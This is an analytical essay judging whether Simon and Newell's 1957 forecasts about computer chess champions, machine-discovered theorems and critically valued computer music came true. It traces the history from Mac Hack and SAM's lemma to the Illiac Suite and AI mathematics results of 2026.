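In June 1994, Simon told Stewart that he had been "off by a factor of four" and that it would take 40 years, not 10, for a computer to be champion. This was a new forecast, since Deep Blue's win was still three years away, and it was off by only six months. It was much easier to make than the original forecast because programs had been beating grandmasters for years and the remaining gap was small enough to measure.

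Gobet reports that after the match Simon liked to point out how small the error was, 30 years instead of 10. But the 30 years are the delay after 1967. The forecast allowed ten years and the event took 40, and Simon himself had compared those two figures in 1994.

He also offered what he called an alibi. He had found the field so exciting that he expected "a huge increase in effort on computer chess, and there wasn't". There is a good deal of truth in this, because a few people working part-time got far enough that more of them would surely have got further. Greenblatt wrote a program that could play in tournaments from scratch in a few months, between other jobs. The program that dominated the 1970s began as a spare-time project by two engineering students at Northwestern University, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* page. Six programs entered the first tournament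 for computers, held in New York in 1970.

Even with extra programmers, a computer world champion by 1967 seems unlikely. Mac Hack examined about 10 positions a second, while Deep Blue examined about 200 million, or 20 million times as many. No number of programmers could have produced a computer that fast in the 1960s.

Better programming can make up for slow hardware, though. The best evidence is Pocket Fritz 4, which ran on a mobile phone and won a 2009 tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It played at a higher level than Deep Blue while searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. This supports Simon's argument that more work on the programs could have brought the date forward, perhaps by many years. But Pocket Fritz 4 still searched some 2,000 times faster than Mac Hack, and its programmers could draw on four decades of other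 people's ideas. A large effort in the 1960s might have reduced the forecast's error from a factor of four to a factor of two or three.

The lack of effort put into chess explains why Simon's forecast failed, but the forecast was still wrong, because the amount of effort was part of what he was forecasting. He had told the operations researchers that he was relying on the speed at which research was progressing, and that speed depended on how many people would do the work. If he had meant his forecast to depend on chess attracting far more researchers, he could have printed that condition next to the one about the rules.

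Simon gave a different defense when Berliner raised the prediction with him in later years. He always said that science needed such predictions because they "galvanized the field toward certain important goals", and he would mention Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. Berliner himself thought that making the prediction "was not a very scientific thing to do". Simon's defense is also hard to reconcile with his complaint that the surge of work on chess never came, because if bold predictions draw people to a problem, the surge should have followed his speech. The work did grow after 1970, but ChessBase's history attributes that largely to the annual computer tournaments, where programmers talked between rounds and picked up each other's ideas.

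### The method that won

The printed forecast does not say how the computer would play, so any method would count towards fulfilling it. The method still matters to how much credit Simon and Newell deserve, because they expected a champion based on the progress of heuristic search, and the machine that beat Kasparov relied mainly on other methods.

Chess programmers use Shannon's 1950 distinction between two types of program. A type A program searches every legal move to a certain depth, while a type B program searches only moves that seem plausible and can therefore look further along them. The Newell, Shaw and Simon program was type B, and so was Mac Hack. In 1973 the Northwestern team replaced their selective program with Chess 4.0, a new type A program. A type B program has to choose the right moves to search every time, because missing one good reply can lose the game. A type A program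 never makes this mistake within its search depth.

A shortcut known as alpha-beta made it practical to look at everything. Suppose a program has found one move that keeps the game level. It tries a second move and sees that the opponent's first reply wins a queen. It can drop the second move at once, because the other replies cannot make that move look any better. With Simon's figure of 20 moves a turn, a search six moves deep, counting both players' moves, reaches 64 million final positions. If the program happens to try the best moves first, alpha-beta cuts this to about 16,000 and gives the same answer.

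Programmers later found a good way to order moves by searching one move deep, then two, then three, and using each pass to decide which moves to try first in the next. Monty Newborn, who helped organize the 1970 tournament, recalled that this took programs from strong amateur level almost to master level within a year or two. Special chess hardware and parallel computers then made programs faster.

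Simon's group also has some claim to this line of work, since the Chessprogramming wiki lists Newell and Simon among several people who invented alpha-beta independently, although John McCarthy, another of them, described the early versions as approximations. Simon also denied that fast machines had eliminated selection. He told Stewart that the best chess computer of 1994 could examine 50 million positions before a move but still needed "tremendous selectivity" to avoid looking at vastly more.

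Alpha-beta search can be called heuristic, but in a loose sense, because it skips only moves that provably can't change the result. The heuristic search described in the 1957 speech can skip the best move. It was also meant to explain human thinking, and Kasparov did not choose his moves by examining 200 million positions a second, as Deep Blue did.

According to Gobet, Simon was "both pleased and disappointed" in 1997, pleased that a computer had beaten the champion and disappointed that brute force had done it. His disappointment was reasonable, because someone who predicts the right event for the wrong reason has shown less foresight than the result suggests and would be a less reliable guide to the next event. Berliner's laughter in the 1950s holds up fairly well by the same standard. He judged that the program he read about was not on the way to master play, and its direct successors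 never reached that level.

After Simon died in 2001, Berliner wrote that a program could not play in the human style until it could learn, and he doubted that anyone would try again now that brute force had succeeded. But in 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing millions of games against itself. It then beat the leading conventional program while searching about a thousandth as many positions. AlphaZero used a neural network trained on its own games to select which moves to examine, and in that respect it was closer to what Simon had in mind than Deep Blue was. Simon and his colleagues, however, had expected to make programs selective by studying how people think and writing down the rules.

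## An important new theorem discovered and proved by 1967

Theorems have no ratings, so checking the second forecast takes more judgment than checking the chess one. The printed wording was that a digital computer "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". That gives four tests, and a fifth comes up whenever a person works alongside the machine:

1. Discovery: did the computer come up with the statement of the theorem, or did a person supply it?
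2. Proof: did the computer find the proof, or only do calculations for one?
3. Novelty: was this the first proof of the theorem?
4. Importance: would mathematicians care about the theorem if a person had proved it?
5. Human share: how much did people contribute along the way?

"Discover" could mean that the computer comes up with the theorem's statement, or only that it finds out that someone's conjecture is true. A proof already establishes that a conjecture is true, so "discover" adds to "prove" only in the first sense. A strict reading therefore requires the computer to come up with the statement, while a lenient one allows a person to supply it.

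The importance test does not count the novelty of a machine's involvement. If it did, almost any early machine proof would pass, because it was news to computer scientists.

### Programs that proved old theorems

Herbert Gelernter wrote his geometry program at IBM at the end of the 1950s. It started from a school theorem and a diagram, worked backward to the facts it would need, and dropped any that were plainly false in the diagram. It found the proofs, but people supplied the theorems. The best-known theorem it proved, about isosceles triangles, is in Euclid, and the proof it found was also ancient.

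The theorems that Hao Wang's program proved were already in *Principia Mathematica*, and so was theorem 2.85, for which the Logic Theorist found a shorter proof. All three programs found proofs, but the theorems they proved were neither new nor important, and the programs had not discovered them.

### SAM's lemma

A much better candidate came from Princeton. *CRT-Aided Semi-Automated Mathematics* (Bennett, Easton and colleagues, 1967) describes five programs called SAM, which were meant to help a mathematician and a computer prove together what neither could prove alone. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for the work.

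The fifth program, SAM V, ran on a large time-shared computer and showed its formulas on a screen. Its main routine, AUTO-LOGIC, started from a list of formulas, usually axioms, and derived consequences by combining formulas and using some to simplify others. As a crude test for triviality, it assumed that a new formula was false and looked briefly for a contradiction. If it found one, it deleted the formula as too easy to be worth keeping. The user watched the list change and could stop the program at any time to delete distracting formulas or add axioms.

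The result belongs to lattice theory. A lattice is a collection of objects in which any two, a and b, have a join and a meet. The join, a ∨ b, is the smallest object that contains both, and the meet, a ∧ b, is the largest object that both contain. For example, the lines and planes through a fixed point in space form a lattice, together with the point and the space itself. The join of two lines is the plane through them, and the meet of two planes is the line where they cross. The smallest object, 0, is the point, and the largest, 1, is the whole space.

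Two objects are complements if their join is 1 and their meet is 0. In the example, a plane and any line that crosses it at the fixed point are complements, so a plane has many complements. This lattice is modular, which means that whenever r lies inside y, (r ∨ t) ∧ y = r ∨ (t ∧ y) for every t.

The mathematician Robert Bumcrot had proved two theorems about complements in modular lattices and left a question open. If a and b each have exactly one complement, and a ∨ b and a ∧ b each have at least one, do a ∨ b and a ∧ b also have exactly one each?

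SAM's lemma shows that the answer to Bumcrot's question is yes. Let r be any complement of a ∨ b, and s any complement of a ∧ b. Then x = r ∨ (s ∧ b) is a complement of a, and y = r ∨ (s ∧ a) is a complement of b. The lemma states that x ∧ y = r. If a and b each have only one complement, x and y are the same for every choice of r and s. Since r equals x ∧ y, r is always the same too, so a ∨ b has exactly one complement. Swapping joins and meets throughout gives the same result for a ∧ b.

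A tidy proof of the lemma takes three steps:

1. Since r lies inside y, the modular law gives x ∧ y = r ∨ ((s ∧ b) ∧ y).
2. The object s ∧ b lies inside a ∨ b. The part of y inside a ∨ b is just s ∧ a, again by the modular law, because r and a ∨ b meet in 0. So (s ∧ b) ∧ y is the same as (s ∧ b) ∧ (s ∧ a), which is s ∧ (a ∧ b).
3. But s is a complement of a ∧ b, so s ∧ (a ∧ b) is 0. That leaves x ∧ y = r.

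The discovery was partly an accident. A mathematician who knew the program's workings was guiding SAM V through the elementary theory of modular lattices. The plan was to have it reprove Bumcrot's results and perhaps attack the open question later. Long before that stage, the mathematician noticed that AUTO-LOGIC had already derived a formula that immediately implied the answer. The mathematician had earlier put a fair amount of work into the question without seeing the key step. Bennett and colleagues do not name the mathematician, but they credit the theorem to "Oglesby, SAM V", so it was most likely Francis Oglesby, a member of the team.

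Their report describes the program as of 30 September 1966, so the result came more than a year before the deadline. Guard, Oglesby and colleagues presented the program in *Semi-Automated Mathematics* (*Journal of the ACM*, 1969).

SAM's lemma meets the forecast's requirement of discovery more clearly than most of the famous computer proofs since. AUTO-LOGIC derived the lemma as one of many consequences, without anyone asking for it. The lemma was new, and the program also proved it.

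The human contribution was large, however. The mathematician chose the subject and the axioms, and recognized the value of the formula, which the program could not do. In an early proof that Bennett and colleagues print, the user also supplied the definitions of x and y from Bumcrot's paper, and held back the associative laws so that the program would work on the other axioms first.

A later experiment suggests that a computer could have produced the proof. Netlib (1988), a software archive, records a run in which OTTER, a theorem prover from Argonne National Laboratory, was given the lemma as a goal. OTTER proved it in under four minutes, generating about 20,000 statements and keeping 300. But nobody knew the lemma in 1966, so nobody could have set it as a goal then.

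SAM's lemma is not important enough to fulfill the forecast. It settles a question from one paper, and its proof is only a few lines long. A person who found it could have published a short note that few mathematicians outside lattice theory would have read. The lemma was a good example of what people and machines could do together, and Bennett and colleagues were excited by it mainly as a "rudimentary demonstration" of that.

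### Simon's claim in 1994

Simon told Stewart that the theorem forecast had come true within its ten-year limit. He now worded the forecast as "a significant mathematical theorem would be proved by a computer". He did not name the theorem, and Stewart questioned him about music and chess but did not ask which theorem he meant.

SAM's lemma is the best candidate from the period, but nothing in the interview connects it to Simon's claim. He may have been thinking of the Logic Theorist, whose proofs of theorems from *Principia* he had described earlier. That would have been a mistake, because the program was already finding such proofs more than a year before the speech.

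The new wording makes the forecast much easier to fulfill. "Significant" is about as demanding as "important", but removing "discover" and "new" means that a person can supply the statement and the theorem can be as old as Euclid. Gelernter's program could then reasonably be said to have fulfilled the forecast, since the theorem about isosceles triangles is a basic one. If the theorems in *Principia* count as significant, the Logic Theorist could too, and the forecast was already true when Simon made it.

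The rewording doesn't help SAM's lemma qualify, since the lemma was new and did come from the program. The lemma was minor, which counts against it under either wording. Simon's claim therefore depends on either counting an old theorem or judging significance generously. Under the printed wording, the forecast had failed by November 1967.

### The four-color theorem and the Robbins conjecture

In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that they are. They showed that every map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a long list. They then used a computer to check that none of these arrangements could occur in the smallest map that needs five colors, so no such map exists.

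The four-color theorem was new and famous, but Guthrie had posed it, and Appel and Haken had worked out the argument. The computer did a calculation they had designed, which is less than finding a proof. Later proofs relied on even longer calculations. *Computers in mathematical proofs* (henry@utzoo.UUCP, 1989), a newsgroup post about an item in *Scientific American*, describes one by Clement Lam of Concordia University. Lam used 3,000 hours on a Cray-1 supercomputer to show that a finite geometry called the projective plane of order 10 does not exist. According to the post, people could in principle check the four-color proof by hand, but not Lam's. That difference matters for trusting the result, but people decided what to calculate in both cases.

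The Robbins conjecture came closer to the forecast. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them make order and grouping irrelevant when terms are joined by "or". The third is:

not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x

Robbins could not prove that these were enough. The logician Alfred Tarski worked on the problem too, included it in a book, and handed it out to students and visitors. On 2 October 1996 William McCune of Argonne gave it to EQP, a program he had written for reasoning about equations, and eight days later EQP produced a proof.

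EQP was a general program that searched for the proof itself, so it did much more than the computer in the four-color proof. People still contributed to the result. Robbins had proposed the statement, and Steve Winker, who had worked on the problem with the Argonne group, had shown that deriving any one of several weaker conditions would be enough to prove it. EQP derived one of them. The theorem's importance is debatable. Several good mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it, but it lies at the edge of mathematics, close to logic, and little else depended on it.

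Other programs were doing the reverse, finding statements for people to prove. In 1995 one found a formula that computes the binary digits of pi from any starting point without computing the earlier ones, and people then proved it. Math Scholar's *Computer theorem prover verifies sophisticated new result* (2021) describes programs that discover identities and theorems as a staple of experimental mathematics. There are so many of these results that any date for the first important one is provisional.

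### The results of 2025 and 2026

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write and rewrite short programs and keeps the ones that score best on a problem. In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and his colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known solution on 23, equaled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said an expert working for a few months might have obtained any one of these results. They were new but minor, and people had chosen the problems.

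More substantial results followed in May 2026. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't*, describe a system in which language models propose proofs and Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks every step. It solved nine of the hundreds of open problems that Paul Erdős left. In the same month, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first "somewhat famous" problem resolved by such a model. Erdős had posed all of these problems, so the results do not pass the discovery test.

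A result from August does better on that test. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

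Claude failed to prove this, but proved that at least 67.2 per cent of these zeros lie on the line. The previous best figure was 41.6 per cent. Norman Levinson had reached a third in 1974, and Brian Conrey two fifths in 1989.

Nobody had asked Claude for this theorem, and Claude came up with the figure in it. In *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Scientific American stressed that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution, but called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of the primes. The theorem has a good claim to be an important new one that a computer discovered and proved. The main objection is that mathematicians had been raising the same lower bound for decades, so Claude improved a familiar kind of statement rather than thinking of a new one.

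In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. It asks whether the equations that describe the motion of fluids can break down. Quanta Magazine explains that the prize version allows mathematically smooth outside forces on the fluid. OpenAI's model proved that the equations do break down. People had posed the question but left both answers open, so the model had to find out which was right.

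The human share in this proof is harder to judge. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* credits OpenAI's internal model with solving the problem, while Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, writes that a model helped OpenAI solve it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on a rival proof, and rumors spread about where OpenAI's proof had come from. OpenAI denied all the allegations. In October it released 706 more results at once.

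### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, "working with Claude". He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Harrison Dupré reports that it would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out.

The proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that he had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several independent proof checkers accepted every step, and two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann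 Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. The Lean community has since published checks that answer the objection about correctness. The objection about understanding is serious for mathematicians, who want to learn from a proof, but it does not affect the forecast, because Simon and Newell never said people would have to understand the computer's theorem.

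Alpöge's own account, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length, is the best evidence on how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the right counterpart in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me".

His example begins with Sergei Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis for function fields, a setting that resembles the whole numbers but is easier to work in. The proof relies on a function that equals zero many times at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Ideas from function fields led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of theta lifts, a tool from another part of number theory, in the same role. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length, which was the square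 root of X for a sum over the numbers up to X.

This resembles the work on SAM's lemma, in which a mathematician also chose the direction and the machine found a step that the person had not seen. But SAM V contributed one formula, while Claude contributed much of a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a separate proof of about 900 pages without AI but had not finished it, so the machine-assisted proof still counts as new.

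Few people expected it so soon. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035, so they underestimated the pace of progress, whereas Simon had overestimated it.

### The earliest date for each reading

| Result | Did the machine discover the statement? | Did it find the proof? | New? | Important? | Human share |
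|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelernter's geometry program, about 1960 | No | Yes | No | No | People supplied the theorems |
| Wang's program for *Principia*, about 1960 | No | Yes | No | No | People supplied the theorems |
| SAM's lemma, by September 1966 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A mathematician guided the search and noticed the result |
| Four-color theorem, 1976 | No | No, it checked cases | Yes | Yes | Appel and Haken devised the argument |
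| Robbins conjecture, October 1996 | No | Yes | Yes | Debatable | Robbins posed it and Winker simplified the task |
| AlphaEvolve's improvements, 2025 | In part | In part | Yes | Mostly not | Mathematicians chose the problems |
| Unit distance conjecture, May 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Erdős posed the question |
| Bound on the zeta zeros, August 2026 | Yes, of a familiar kind | Yes | Yes | Yes | A staff member set a harder problem |
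| Navier–Stokes problem, September 2026 | The answer, but not the question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accounts differ |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | No | Yes, with Alpöge | Yes | Yes | Alpöge chose the approach |

Dropping the requirement that the theorem be important would weaken Simon's forecast too much, because predicting that a computer would prove some new theorem, however small, would have been far less bold. Without that requirement, SAM's lemma fulfills the forecast by 30 September 1966, with a slippage ratio of 0.89.

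On the lenient reading, a person may pose the question, but the computer has to find the proof. The earliest date is then 10 October 1996, when EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, and the ratio is 3.9. Deep Blue beat Kasparov seven months later, so the chess and theorem forecasts were late by almost the same factor. If the Robbins conjecture is considered too marginal, the date becomes May 2026, when the unit distance result appeared, and the ratio is 6.9. Counting the four-color theorem would make the date 1976 and the ratio 1.9, but would require treating case checking as finding a proof.

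On the strict reading, the computer must supply the statement as well as the proof. The best date for that is 10 August 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude's bound on the zeta zeros, and the ratio is again 6.9. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a far greater achievement but does not qualify, because the statement was Riemann's. A strict judge could also reject the August result, arguing that "discover" requires a new kind of statement rather than a better figure in an old one. Then no result in the table fulfills the forecast, and SAM's lemma fails only because it was not important.

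## The Illiac Suite and the computer music of the forecast's own decade

When Simon predicted in a 1957 speech that a computer would write music that critics valued, a computer had already written a string quartet. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson, two chemists at the University of Illinois, finished the *Illiac Suite* on the university's ILLIAC computer in November 1956. Simon mentioned the ILLIAC's music in the speech, and in 1994 he cited the suite as evidence that the forecast had come true.

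### From rubber molecules to counterpoint

Hiller had taken a doctorate in chemistry at Princeton, where he also studied music with the composers Milton Babbitt and Roger Sessions. At Illinois he used the ILLIAC to study synthetic rubber. A program could build a model of a rubber molecule by adding links in random directions, rejecting any step that led back to a point the chain already occupied. In a 1983 interview reprinted in Bewley (2004), *Lejaren A. Hiller*, Hiller recalled that the music began when he realized he could keep the random steps but replace the geometry of carbon bonds with the rules of counterpoint, the craft of combining several melodies. He and Isaacson did the work "as a bootleg job at night". Hiller took it more seriously after Babbitt told him it was an interesting idea.

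The rules came from strict counterpoint, an exercise for music students that J. J. Fux set out in 1725, following the style of the sixteenth-century composer Palestrina. In *Experimental Music*, Hiller and Isaacson (1959) describe numbering the white notes of two octaves from 0 to 14. The ILLIAC produced random numbers in that range, up to about a thousand a second, and tested each one against the rules until one passed. If fifty tries produced nothing usable, it erased what it had written and started again. The computer printed its results as numbers, which people copied out as notes.

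In an earlier trial, the program had thrown away the whole melody at the first mistake, so it finished long melodies less often than short ones. Replacing only the bad note was more efficient. Hiller and Isaacson also thought this was closer to how a composer works, trying notes until one fits and erasing finished work only when none does.

A small example shows the method. The ILLIAC had to make its random numbers by arithmetic, and the book illustrates this with the fraction 0.2718 and the seven numbers from 0 to 6. Multiplying 0.2718 by 7 gives 1.9026, so the first number is 1. Multiplying the remainder, 0.9026, by 7 gives 6.3182, so the second is 6. Going on in the same way produces 1, 6, 2, 1, 4, 0, 6, 6, 6, 2, 4, 5, 1. Let the numbers 0 to 6 stand for the notes C, D, E, F, G, A and B, from low to high, and take two of the program's rules:

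1. After a leap, which is any move larger than one step, the melody must either repeat the note or move by one step.
2. No note may sound three times in a row.

The melody has to begin and end on C.

| Numbers drawn | Notes | Result | Melody so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | Keep: one step up from C | C D |
| 6 | B | Keep: a leap, but the last move was a step | C D B |
| 2, 1, 4, 0 | E, D, G, C | Reject: each would be a second leap in a row | C D B |
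| 6 | B | Keep: a repeat | C D B B |
| 6, 6 | B, B | Reject: a third B in a row | C D B B |
| 2 | E | Keep: a leap, but the last move was a repeat | C D B B E |
| 4, 5 | G, A | Reject: a second leap in a row | C D B B E |
| 1 | D | Keep: one step down | C D B B E D |

Adding the closing C, one step below D, gives the melody C D B B E D C. Choosing the five notes between the first and last C took thirteen random numbers.

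The full counterpoint program tried fewer notes that were bound to fail. After a leap, it chose at random between a step down, a repeat and a step up, because no other move could pass the tests. That is a little like heuristic search, but the program still chose many notes blindly and relied on the tests to reject the bad ones. Simon's music forecast therefore extended a line of work that mostly used a different method from his own.

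Hiller and Isaacson wrote sixteen rules for four-voice music. Some applied to a single melody, some to the chords the voices made, and some to the way voices moved from one chord to the next. The program wrote one chord at a time, usually from the cello's note up to the first violin's.

### Probability tables in the last movement

For the suite's fourth movement, Hiller and Isaacson dropped the counterpoint rules and used probabilities. The program chose an interval, the distance in pitch from one note to another, and some intervals were likelier than others. Each of the thirteen possible intervals had a weight from 1 to 13. The weights add up to 91, so:

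chance of an interval = its weight ÷ 91

There were two basic sets of weights. The harmonic set favored intervals that sound smooth, such as the octave, and the proximity set favored small ones. These are some of the entries:

| Interval | Harmonic weight | Chance | Proximity weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the same note | 13 | 14.3% | 13 | 14.3% |
| Octave (C to the next C) | 12 | 13.2% | 1 | 1.1% |
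| Fifth (C to G) | 11 | 12.1% | 6 | 6.6% |
| Major third (C to E) | 9 | 9.9% | 9 | 9.9% |
| Half step (E to F) | 3 | 3.3% | 12 | 13.2% |
| Tritone (F to B) | 1 | 1.1% | 7 | 7.7% |

The harmonic weights produced melodies full of leaps and broken chords, while the proximity weights produced more steps and scale fragments. The program chose notes using a Markov chain, a process in which the chances for the next event depend on what has already happened. In the simplest passages, it drew each interval independently of the one before, so each new note depended only on the previous note. In others, the last interval changed the weights for the next. After a repeat, another repeat became much less likely, and with the proximity weights a small interval tended to follow a large one.

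In their notes to the published score, *Illiac Suite for String Quartet*, Hiller and Isaacson (1957) call the coda, or closing passage, "a simple closed structure generated by the computer". On strong beats the program measured intervals from a home note, C, however long ago that note had sounded. On weak beats it mostly moved by small intervals from the preceding note. The home note shifted to F, then to G, and finally back to C, a common pattern for ending a piece. Every two measures the program subtracted one from every weight, so the least favored intervals dropped out first, and by the end only C was left.

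### The four movements and the choices people made

Each movement of the suite reports one experiment:

1. The first has short melodies, heard alone, then in two parts and then in four, under some of the counterpoint rules. The program wrote fifty solo melodies of each length from three to twelve notes, and Hiller and Isaacson used every tenth one.
2. The second begins with random white notes and adds rules in stages until the result is nearly correct strict counterpoint in four parts.
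3. The third brings in the black notes, along with rhythm, loudness and playing instructions such as plucking the strings. It ends with tone rows, orderings of all twelve notes that modernist composers used as raw material.
4. The fourth uses the probability tables.

Hiller and Isaacson chose the string quartet as the medium and arranged the results into movements. They set the speeds and meters, moved some parts by an octave or two to suit the instruments, and added a few plucked chords to the first movement. In the fourth movement, they marked the loudness and reduced some passages to two players.

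The composers wanted "average rather than superior results", so instead of picking out the best music, they took samples at fixed intervals or used a table of random numbers to choose. According to the University of Illinois' *Illiac Suite* page, the third movement came out too dissonant and needed changes outside the program. The book describes a different remedy, in which the composers added three rules to the program and kept the version without those rules in the piece for contrast.

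People therefore decided most of the suite's form, though the computer generated most of its notes. According to Hiller and Isaacson, the coda of the fourth movement is the only self-contained structure that the ILLIAC produced completely. They also wrote that the suite was meant as "a laboratory notebook" and that presenting a work of art was not their main aim. This makes it an odd candidate for fulfilling Simon's forecast, which was about aesthetic value. They chose typical results from the program, and its best ones would have given critics a better piece to judge.

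Hiller and Isaacson thought the first movement, which never leaves the key of C, had a static but "not necessarily unpleasant effect", and that the rhythms of the third were too repetitive. They also listed what future programs would need, including themes that return and develop, imitation between the voices, and standard forms such as the fugue and the sonata. Listeners value much of the classical repertoire for these features.

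### The first performance and the reaction

On 9 August 1956, a quartet played the first three movements, still without the third movement's coda, in a lounge of the university's student union. The cellist, Robert Swenson, belonged to the resident professional quartet, and the other three players were graduate students. Hiller needed recordings for a talk to computer scientists in Los Angeles later that month.

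Newspapers across the country printed a United Press story, and the *Washington Post* ran an article under the headline "'Brain' Makes like Bach for Scientists". Hiller recalled going from "total obscurity as a composer" to the front page. Almost all the coverage that he and Isaacson list in their book comes from newspapers and popular science writing, with *Musical America* the only music magazine. The coverage is evidence that a composing computer was news, but it is little help in judging whether critics admired the music.

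Hiller remembered a mostly hostile reaction from musicians. In the interview that Bewley reprints, he says people saw him as a scientist "who should know better than to meddle in musical matters", and that the "hostility index was extremely high". Some of the hostility was about his background rather than the piece, since he complained that people took him for an ex-chemist who probably didn't know elementary harmony. He was recalling old slights after 27 years and may have exaggerated them, but the reception he describes is the opposite of what the forecast required.

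There were exceptions. Vladimir Ussachevsky, who worked on electronic music at Columbia University, made a special trip to Illinois to ask about the project, then arranged for *New Music Edition*, a quarterly whose editorial board he chaired, to publish the score in 1957. In 1962 the composer Iannis Xenakis wrote to Hiller asking for a copy of the book. Xenakis's letter and Babbitt's encouragement suggest interest in the method, which a composer could find promising without liking the suite. Ussachevsky's decision to publish the score is closer to a judgment of the music, but he too had first come to learn about the experiments.

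### Other computer music before the deadline

Computers played tunes before they composed any. Tech Brew's *Brief History of AI Music* (2023) mentions a 1951 BBC recording of a computer playing "Baa Baa Black Sheep". The recording is not relevant to the forecast, because people had written the tune.

By 1956, at least two other groups had programs that composed music. Martin Klein and Douglas Bolitho used a Datatron computer at the Burroughs Corporation in California to write a popular song, "Push-Button Bertha". Like Hiller and Isaacson, they generated random numbers and kept those that fitted musical rules. According to New Music USA's *Automation Divine*, the song debuted on television a month before the Illinois concert. At Harvard, Frederick Brooks and three fellow graduate students had a computer analyze hymn tunes and generate new ones from the statistics. Brooks later said that it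 took three years, "but we got stuff you could pass off on any choir".

Brooks's standard differs from Simon's. A choir that sings a computer's hymn without noticing anything odd has found it ordinary, and plenty of ordinary hymns have little aesthetic value. The Harvard tunes could therefore pass as human work and still fall short of Simon's forecast. A piece that critics admired would meet the forecast even if it was too strange to pass as human work.

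Hiller's next large computer piece was the *Computer Cantata*, which he made with Robert Baker. Their paper *Computer Cantata* describes the piece as the result of studies from the spring of 1963 and the first large-scale computer composition from the Illinois studio since the suite. They designed the studies to test the efficiency and ease of use of MUSICOMP, a programming system for composing. The cantata is a better candidate than the suite in one respect, since it came after the speech and well before the deadline, but the composers were again mainly testing a tool.

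In 1965 Ray Kurzweil, then 17 and later a well-known computer scientist, appeared on the American game show *I've Got a Secret* and played a piano piece that he said a computer had composed. The secret made good television because, eight years into the forecast's ten-year period, most viewers would not have expected a computer to compose music.

The most ambitious project of the period, *HPSCHD*, premiered in May 1969, eighteen months after the forecast's deadline. In 1967 Hiller had begun helping John Cage, the composer best known for using chance in music, with the computer side of a work for harpsichord. It grew into a full collaboration with seven harpsichords, 208 tapes and thousands of slides, and about 8,000 people came to the premiere.

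Walter Reitman and his collaborator Sánchez, psychologists who shared Simon's approach, also studied how people compose music, hoping to model the thinking involved. Bell (2020), in *On fugues and functionalism*, reports that Reitman thought their work exposed the limits of Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, and that it led to a new and significantly different program called Argus. The General Problem Solver, one of the leading problem-solving programs, therefore seems to have been a poor fit for music, and the pieces that people actually heard came from random numbers and rules.

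### Simon's listening test

In the 1994 interview, Stewart suggested that any verdict on the music forecast must be "pretty subjective". Simon replied, "Not at all." He said he had played recordings of the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata* to "several professional musicians" without telling them what the music was, and they told him they found it "aesthetically interesting". He added that he had never said it had to be great music, so it "passed my test".

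He was partly right about subjectivity. Aesthetic value may be a matter of taste, but it is possible to check whether critics have accepted a piece. He was also right to hide the composer's identity. Musicians who resented a chemist's machine might have dismissed the music without hearing it, and others might have praised it because a machine had written it.

The test has serious weaknesses otherwise. Simon did not specify how many people he meant by "several," name them, or say when he asked them or how he chose them. He apparently did not include any pieces by human composers for comparison, which makes the answer hard to evaluate, since a musician might call nearly every unfamiliar modern piece interesting. Simon also wanted a favorable reply, though the listeners may not have known that.

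They seem to have been performers or composers, whereas the forecast was about critics. Professional musicians can judge a string quartet at least as well as critics can, so on a lenient reading the difference hardly matters. But critics give their opinions in public, where others can dispute them, while a remark made to Simon after a private hearing commits the speaker to much less.

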